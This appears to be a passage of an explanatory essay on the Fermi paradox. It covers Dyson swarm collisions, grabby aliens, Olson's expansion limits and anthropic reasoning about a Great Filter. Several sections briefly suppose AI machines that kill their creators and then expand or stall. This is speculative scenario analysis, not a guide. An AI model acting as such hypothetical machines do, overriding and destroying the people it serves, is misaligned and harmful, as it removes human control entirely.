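A Dyson swarm would not outlast its builders for long. Its collectors have to avoid one another, and once their guidance fails, they begin to collide at high speed. Each collision throws out fragments that can destroy more collectors, so the collisions multiply quickly and eventually grind the swarm into dust.

Lacki shows that the time before an average collector is hit is roughly its orbital period divided by the share of the star's light that the swarm blocks. The exact figure also depends on how the orbits are arranged. For completely random orbits at about the Earth's distance from a Sun-like star, the time is 0.16 years divided by that share.

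| Swarm around a Sun-like star | Share of starlight blocked | Time before an average collector is hit |
|---|---|---|
| Complete Dyson swarm | 100% | 2 months |
| Partial swarm | 10% | 1.6 years |
| Thin swarm | 1% | 16 years |
| 340 objects as wide as the Earth | 0.000015% | 1 million years |

Builders might make the thinnest swarm in the table as a signal, so that observers in any direction would sometimes see an object cross the star. Because the fragments multiply, destruction can be much faster than the times in the table suggest. Lacki estimates that it takes only about two days for the complete swarm and about 41,000 years for the 340 large objects.

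Builders could delay the first collisions by choosing orbits that don't cross. But the gravity of planets or companion stars can make orbits cross within some millions of years, and pressure from the star's light can also disturb them. Lacki therefore expects most large swarms to be short-lived unless something maintains them.

The remaining dust would also absorb starlight and glow in the infrared. Suazo and colleagues note that their model of a Dyson sphere is identical to a standard model of a thin dust disc, so astronomers would probably mistake the dust for an ordinary debris disc.

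Swarms around M dwarfs, where the Hephaistos candidates are, would break up even faster because their collectors would orbit closer in. In Lacki's example, a collector in a complete swarm with random orbits lasts about 18 hours. If astronomers confirmed a dense swarm around such a star, it would therefore be good evidence that something was still maintaining the swarm when the light left.

So a galaxy could also have been full of swarms in the past and look normal today. Suppose swarms last for only ten million years of a galaxy's ten billion. At any one time, just one in a thousand of the galaxies that ever had swarms would still have them. The WISE limit of one in 33,000 would then be consistent with swarms having taken over about 3% of galaxies at some point. The galaxy searches are therefore much better evidence against machines that expand detectably and keep going than against machines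 that expand and later stall.

### Damaged planets and old signals

If a civilisation and its machines die before they have built much in space, the clearest trace may be damage to their planet. In 2016, Adam Stevens, Duncan Forgan and Jack O'Malley-James considered how several kinds of self-destruction would look from another star. A nuclear war could fill the atmosphere with dust and destroy much of its ozone. After an engineered plague, decaying bodies would release unusual amounts of some gases. Tiny self-copying machines that consumed the planet's life might leave a layer of fine dust, which could last until geological processes buried it.

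Some of these effects would be too faint to detect, but with larger telescopes we might see big changes in a planet's atmosphere. We would need to look at the right time, because dust settles and ozone recovers. If one civilisation in the Galaxy died in a nuclear war every hundred years, and its planet showed the damage for ten, the chance that any planet showed such damage at a given moment would be only about one in ten. Even if we found one, it would be hard to tell whether any machines had survived there.

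Radio signals keep travelling after their sender has gone. Suppose a species broadcasts for 200 years and then dies out. A planet 10,000 light years away would receive the broadcasts for 200 years, starting 9,800 years after the species died out.

These old signals don't increase the number of civilisations we could hear at once. If a new civilisation appeared every 100 years and broadcast for 200, about two senders would be alive at any time, and about two signals would be passing the Earth. But most of the Galaxy is thousands of light years away, so the senders of the signals we received would probably be dead. A signal would therefore show that a civilisation had existed, but not whether it or its machines still did.

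The table compares these traces for different outcomes.

| What happens to the machines | Trace | How long it lasts | Whether present instruments would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fill a galaxy with warm swarms and maintain them | The whole galaxy glows in the infrared | As long as they maintain the swarms | Yes, if they capture most of the starlight; in some dust-poor galaxies, down to about 5% |
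| They fill a galaxy with very cold swarms | Submillimetre or microwave glow | As long as they maintain the swarms | Only if they enclose the whole galaxy |
| They expand quietly | Small probes and mines | Indefinitely if maintained; perhaps hundreds of millions of years for a mine on the Moon | A large mine on the Moon, possibly; a small probe, probably not |
| They stay at home and build a large swarm | One star with extra infrared light | As long as they maintain the swarm | Within about 1,000 light years, if it captures at least 10% of the light, though dust and galaxies look similar |
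| They stay at home and use little energy | Faint heat, perhaps radio signals | As long as they run | No, unless they send a strong signal our way |
| They stall after building swarms | Colliding collectors, then dust | Days to years for a dense swarm with random orbits; up to millions of years for sparse or well-arranged ones | Possibly before it breaks up; the dust would look natural |
| They fail along with their creators in a war | A damaged atmosphere | Years to decades | Probably not |
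| They stop after sending signals | Radio waves still crossing space | At any one place, as long as the original broadcast | Only if the signal is strong and we are listening as it passes |

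## Whether an empty sky could still hide expanding machines

If machines had taken over the Solar System a billion years ago, humans would never have evolved. Species like ours can arise only in places that such machines have not reached, so we should expect to find ourselves in one of those places even if machines have filled most of the universe.

This is an observer selection effect, in which the conditions that let someone make an observation also bias what they see. *Observer selection effects* gives an everyday example. If you keep joining one of two queues at random, and one is twice as slow as the other, you spend two-thirds of your waiting time in the slow one. So when you wonder which queue you are in, it is usually the slow one, even though you chose it only half the time.

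If machines had filled 90% of all galaxies and new species evolved only in the other 10%, every new species would find its own galaxy empty. We therefore can't infer from the emptiness of the Milky Way alone how many other galaxies are full. One commenter under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* compared this to asteroids, since nobody observes an asteroid impact that has already wiped them out. But we can estimate the danger from asteroids by counting craters on the Moon, and we can also look for machines in distant galaxies. Whether we would see any depends largely on how fast they travel.

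The selection effect applies only to machines that would have prevented us from evolving. Small probes that leave living planets alone, like the ones Ivliev describes, could already be here. If so, we have missed them only because they are hard to see.

### How much warning we would get

Suppose machines set out from a place at distance D and spread at speed v. Their light travels at speed c and arrives first, so we could see them coming for

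D/v − D/c.

| Speed of the frontier, as a fraction of light speed | Warning from 100,000 light years away | Warning from a billion light years away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900,000 years | 9 billion years |
| 0.5 | 100,000 years | 1 billion years |
| 0.9 | 11,000 years | 110 million years |
| 0.999 | 100 years | 1 million years |

The last column ignores the expansion of the universe, and both columns assume the machines are visible from the start. At 0.999 of light speed, machines from the far side of the Galaxy would be visible for only about a century before they arrived. A commenter under Lewis's post estimated that a species has less than 200 years between becoming detectable and building superhuman AI. Such a species would therefore be very unlikely to be looking while the machines were visible.

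The energy needed wouldn't rule out such a speed. A 10-kilogram probe at 0.999 of light speed has as much kinetic energy as humanity now uses in about 11 days. Dust would be a bigger problem, because hitting a millionth of a gram of it would release as much energy as half a ton of TNT. The probe would also have to slow down at its destination, and the commenters had only speculative ideas about how.

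Stops to copy probes slow the frontier. If probes travel at almost light speed but spend 100 years copying themselves after every 10 light years, the frontier advances at only 9% of light speed. If the expansion began on the far side of the Galaxy, we would then have about a million years' warning. The machines could avoid the stops by sending a probe directly from home to every star. Between galaxies the stops hardly matter, because a century of copying adds little to a journey of a million years.

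### Why speed does not explain our late arrival

Fast machines would be hard to see, but another commenter replied that this doesn't resolve the Fermi paradox. If intelligent life were common and usually expanded, it would soon claim most of the places where new species could evolve, so nearly all the species that ever saw an empty sky would have lived long before us.

For example, suppose that species became possible in our Galaxy five billion years ago and have appeared at a steady rate since. Suppose also that one of them starts an expansion every 100 million years on average, and that the first expansion quickly claims the whole Galaxy. The chance that the Galaxy is still unclaimed today is then e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 in 10²². Of all the species that ever see an empty sky, the same fraction appear this late or later. The machines' speed barely matters, because even a slow expansion crosses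 the Galaxy in only a few million years.

The commenter who defended fast expansion conceded that humanity's late arrival was "worrying". So if expansions are common across the universe, they must be rare within any one galaxy, or almost none can have started until recently.

### Olson's limits on how often expansions start

In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, Olson (2015) used our presence in an untouched galaxy to estimate how often expansions begin. He assumed that civilisations able to take over a galaxy would often go on to other galaxies, since they would have the means and the motive. His conclusions hold if about one in ten does so, but he says they would need revision if only one in a thousand did.

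In his model, expansions start at random places and grow as spheres. If E is the average number of expansions that should have covered any given point by now, the untouched share of the universe is e⁻ᴱ, or about 37% when E is 1.

This gives a rough limit if we ignore the growth of space. Suppose expansions have started at a steady rate for five billion years, spread at half the speed of light, and left 37% of the universe untouched. With about two million galaxies in every cube a billion light years across, at most about one expansion can have started per 160 million galaxies in each billion years. If every galaxy produced 1,000 civilisations that reached the AI stage over those five billion years, each had at most about a one in 32 billion chance of starting an expansion between galaxies. That limit is far stricter than the one from the infrared searches, but it applies only if the machines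 cross between galaxies.

The same reasoning shows how many expansions we should see. We can see one if its light has had time to reach us but its machines haven't. At any moment in the past, the places from which light could have reached us by now fill a sphere, and the places from which machines could have reached us fill a smaller one inside it. The volumes of the two spheres are in the ratio 1 to v³, with v as a fraction of light speed. So for every expansion that should have reached us by now, there should be about 1/v³ − 1 that we can see coming. That is 999 at a tenth of light speed, seven at half light speed and 0.37 at nine-tenths. (These figures are slightly too high, because some of the expansions would have started in space that others had already taken.)

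Olson's full calculations allow for the growth of space and changes in how fast planets form. He ran 81 scenarios, varying the expansion speed, the rate at which life appears and how late humanity arrived. In nearly all of them, we would have to look at least 250 million light years away to see one galaxy-spanning civilisation on average. At an expansion speed of 0.9 of light speed, the average number visible was below one however far we looked. Given these results, we should not be surprised that a search of about 100,000 nearby galaxies found nothing.

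Olson (2018) concluded in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* that we might see no civilisations beyond the Milky Way even if they had already filled a substantial fraction of the universe. So expanding machines could be common across the universe, but only if they are extremely rare per galaxy.

### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) explains why most expansions might have started recently. It calls a civilisation "grabby" if it spreads in every direction at a common speed, clearly changes how its territory looks, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. New grabby civilisations can start only outside the territory of existing ones.

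The model has three parameters.

| Parameter | What Hanson and colleagues fit it to | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How steeply the chance of a start rises with time | The timing of events in Earth's history | A power of about 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| How often grabby civilisations start | The date at which humans appeared | About one per million galaxies |
| How fast they expand | The fact that we see none | More than half the speed of light |

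The first parameter comes from the idea of hard steps, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. A hard step is a development, such as the origin of life, that would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If h such steps must happen in a row, the chance that a planet completes them all by time T is proportional to T to the power h. With six hard steps, a planet that has twice as long is 64 times as likely to complete them.

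On the rare planets that succeed, the gaps between hard steps tend to be about equal, however hard each step is. The gap between the last step and the end of the planet's habitable period has the same average length. Earth is habitable for about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. Dividing 5.4 by 1.1 gives about five equal gaps, or about four hard steps. Life may have appeared within 0.4 billion years of Earth becoming habitable, which suggests 12 or 13 steps. Hanson and colleagues settle on six as a cautious middle value and apply the same kind of rule to whole galaxies.

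This steep rise answers the objection about our late arrival. If the chance that an expansion has begun grows as the sixth power of time, only 1/64 as many expansions would have begun when the universe was half its present age as by now. Most of space could then stay empty for many billions of years before filling quickly.

Hanson and colleagues set the second parameter by treating our date as a typical start date for a grabby civilisation. They think this works even if our descendants never expand. Similarly, someone on a strange planet who can tell that they could jump 1.3 metres, instead of the usual half a metre, knows that gravity is weak there even if they never jump.

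The estimate of the third parameter, expansion speed, depends on the selection effect. By the time a typical grabby civilisation starts, others would control a third to a half of the universe. If they expanded slowly, we would probably see their territories, most of which would look far larger than the full Moon. If they expanded at close to light speed, those near enough for us to see would usually have arrived already, and we wouldn't be here to look. Hanson and colleagues find speeds below about a third of light speed very hard to reconcile with an empty sky.

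"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that expanding, or "grabby", civilisations now control 40 to 50% of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to two billion years. It also estimates that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

### What the model implies about civilisations that stall

Hanson and colleagues assume that grabby civilisations start out as quiet ones, and that one in R quiet civilisations becomes grabby. In the earlier arithmetic, 1/R corresponds to 1 − s, the chance that a civilisation leaves something that expands visibly. The rarer this change is, the more quiet civilisations there must be for each grabby one.

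With the middle estimate of six for the power, R must be over 10,000 for us to expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our Galaxy. If one civilisation in ten left machines that expanded, R would be 10, and the expected number of other civilisations in the Galaxy's history would be at most about 0.001. The empty sky is therefore compatible with AI takeovers usually leading to expansion, provided that hardly any civilisations have existed.

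For us to find a quiet civilisation active in our Galaxy today, R, the ratio of quiet civilisations to expanding ones, would have to be over ten million if quiet civilisations last a million years. The required ratio falls as they last longer, but it is still about 100,000 if they leave machines that run at home for 100 million years.

### Doubts about the model

The model partly rests on a claim that humans are early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last about 2,000 times as long, so we might expect most advanced life to appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues argue that grabby civilisations explain why we are here now, since they will soon fill the universe and so set a deadline for anyone else to evolve.

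Our early arrival needs much less explanation if small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life, perhaps because their flares strip planets' atmospheres, for instance. With six hard steps and planets that stay habitable for ten billion years at most, we would be among roughly the first 10% of advanced life, which isn't very surprising. If planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we would be among the first 1%. Hanson and colleagues reply that life could take many different paths, including on ocean worlds, where most of these problems matter less. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* tested the deadline in a simplified version of the model and found its effect "weak (but present)".

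The speed estimate has a different weakness, which is that it assumes we would recognise grabby territory from afar. If the machines change their territory only subtly, we can't infer from the empty sky how fast they travel. Hanson and colleagues suggest that astronomers could then look for faint circular borders where changed galaxies meet unchanged ones.

Moore (2022), in a review with the same title as the paper, calls the paper a significant advance but finds some of its assumptions questionable. One of Moore's readers objected that endless expansion may be a modern human habit that aliens don't share. Another gave the familiar reply that a few exceptions are enough. A few expanding civilisations would indeed eventually fill the universe, but that doesn't mean any exist. If the chance of becoming grabby were extremely low, there would be no grabby civilisations to set a deadline.

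### Whether it matters that the expanders are machines

The model describes expanders only by their behaviour, so machines whose creators died before the first launch would count as grabby if they kept spreading and visibly changed their territory. Hanson and colleagues expect expansion because behaviour that leads to colonisation tends to spread, and they call individual motives "mostly irrelevant" to that process.

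The creators' deaths could still affect the parameters. If creators often leave machines that can't run without help, R is higher. If nothing drives the machines to spread quickly, the expansion may be slower. The settler fleet would count only if its work were visible from other galaxies, and a few towns on each planet wouldn't be.

The assumption that grabby territory lasts is less plausible if the machines might stall. If they filled a million galaxies and then broke down after 100 million years, life could begin again on the planets they left behind, and the new species might see an empty sky. A galaxy's untouched appearance would then be weaker evidence that nobody had ever claimed it, and Olson's limits would be looser too. Hanson and colleagues mention that parts of a grabby civilisation might die out, but leave this for future work.

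### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

The lateness objection and the grabby model both use our position in time as evidence. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from such evidence. *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, a post about Grace's thesis, describes two popular rules for doing so.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the probability that you are in a possible world is proportional to the share of its observers who could be you. To calculate that share, you have to choose a reference class, the set of beings who count as observers. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the probability is proportional to the number of observers who could be you.

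Suppose two possible worlds are equally likely before any evidence is considered. In the early-filter world, only one civilisation ever reaches our stage, with ten billion people, and it later has 990 billion descendants. In the late-filter world, 1,000 civilisations of ten billion people each reach our stage, and all of them soon die out. People at our stage see an empty sky in both worlds.

| Rule | Who counts as an observer | Chance that we are in the late-filter world |
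|---|---|---|
| SIA | Makes no difference here | 99.9% |
| SSA | Only people at our stage | 50% |
| SSA | People at our stage and their descendants | 99% |

SIA favours the late filter because 1,000 times as many people are at our stage in that world. SSA favours neither world if only people at our stage count, because everyone who counts is then at our stage in both worlds. If descendants count as well, only 1% of the people in the early-filter world are at our stage, compared with 100% in the late-filter world, which has no descendants. SSA then favours the late filter, and this reasoning is the basis of the "doomsday argument".

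Machines make the choice of reference class harder. Suppose the 990 billion descendants are instead machines that killed their creators. The second version of SSA still gives 99% if the machines count as observers, but 50% if they aren't conscious and don't count. The result for SIA doesn't change.

### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

Grace applied the self-indication assumption (SIA) to the Great Filter in March 2010. SIA gives more weight to worlds where many civilisations reach our stage, and therefore to worlds where the early steps are easy. Since the empty sky requires a large filter, most of it must then come after our stage.

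Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), compares three principles, SIA, SSA and one based on how likely it is that anyone in a world has exactly your experiences. At most one of them can be right, but the thesis finds that all three can imply a higher risk of human extinction than we would otherwise expect. SIA and the third principle do so reliably, while SSA gives different results under some ways of applying it.

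As described earlier, Grace also took the silence as evidence against an expanding AI. To test whether this holds if the machines expand too fast for us to see them coming, we can add a third world to the example, in which up to 1,000 civilisations could reach our stage one after another. Each has a one in ten chance of starting such an expansion, and the first expansion prevents any more civilisations from appearing, so on average only about ten ever reach our stage.

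If the three worlds are equally likely at first, SIA weights them in the ratio 1 to 1,000 to 10. The late-filter world then has a probability of about 99%, and the expanding-AI world about 1%. So even invisible expansion is unlikely under SIA, because it reduces the number of people who could be us. Under SSA, with only people at our stage in the reference class, each world keeps its probability of one in three. Grace's conclusion about AI therefore depends heavily on SIA.

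A comment on *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* reaches much the same practical conclusion as Lewis, that we should worry less about AI relative to other threats. Neither argument covers an AI that kills its creators and then stalls.

The post *SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's original argument left out time. We know roughly how old the Galaxy is, and the filter's effects depend on when a civilisation appears. A young galaxy may be empty because nobody has had time to expand, even if most civilisations eventually will.

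SIA may also favour the view that we live in a simulation. If an advanced civilisation could run computer simulations of people like us, simulated people might vastly outnumber others. A commenter under Lewis's post considered a one in a million chance that they outnumber others by billions to one. SIA multiplies that small chance by the billions, which makes a simulation the likelier explanation of our experience. Its builders would presumably have survived to become very advanced, whereas a late filter predicts that civilisations like ours rarely do. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that this possibility weakens the case for a late filter.

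### Whether the empty sky needs explaining at all

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the silence seems puzzling only because people are overconfident when they use the Drake equation, usually multiplying one best guess for each factor as if they knew every value exactly.

Using only best guesses can make an empty galaxy seem far too unlikely, as a toy example shows. Suppose that the chance of intelligent life arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make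 intelligent life extremely rare.

For the real calculation, Sandberg and colleagues chose a range for each factor based on current scientific knowledge. The widest range, for the origin of life, spanned the 200 orders of magnitude mentioned earlier. The average number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy was 27 million, but the median was only 0.32. Before taking the empty sky into account, they estimated a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

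Taking the empty sky into account raises the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on what we count as evidence. Finding no signals from 1,000 nearby stars gives the lowest figure, and the absence of any interstellar settlement gives the highest. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe rises to between 39% and 85%. The evidence mostly lowers the estimate of how likely life is to begin, which was the most uncertain factor. It hardly changes the estimate of how long civilisations last. Sandberg and colleagues therefore think that the filter is probably behind us and that the empty sky is only very weak evidence that we will soon die out.

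We could be alone in this sense even if other civilisations came before us. As in Garrett's calculation, the Drake equation leaves out civilisations that have already died, and any of them could have left machines. The figure of 99.6% does allow for earlier civilisations, but its calculation assumes that they would have settled the Galaxy permanently, so it can't also be evidence that machines keep expanding after their creators die.

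SIA also conflicts with this way of dissolving the paradox. In the toy example, SIA gives more weight to cases where civilisations are common, so the chance that we are alone, before we look at the sky, falls from 21% to less than 0.4%. Someone who rejects SIA can therefore reasonably find an empty galaxy unsurprising, but accepting it means the silence still has to be explained.

Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion about the filter could change if uncertainty about the early steps spanned less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the share of civilisations that become detectable were radically uncertain. They let that share vary only from 1% to 100%. If an obstacle common to all machines could make visible expansion as rare as the origin of life might be, the empty sky would also be evidence for that obstacle.
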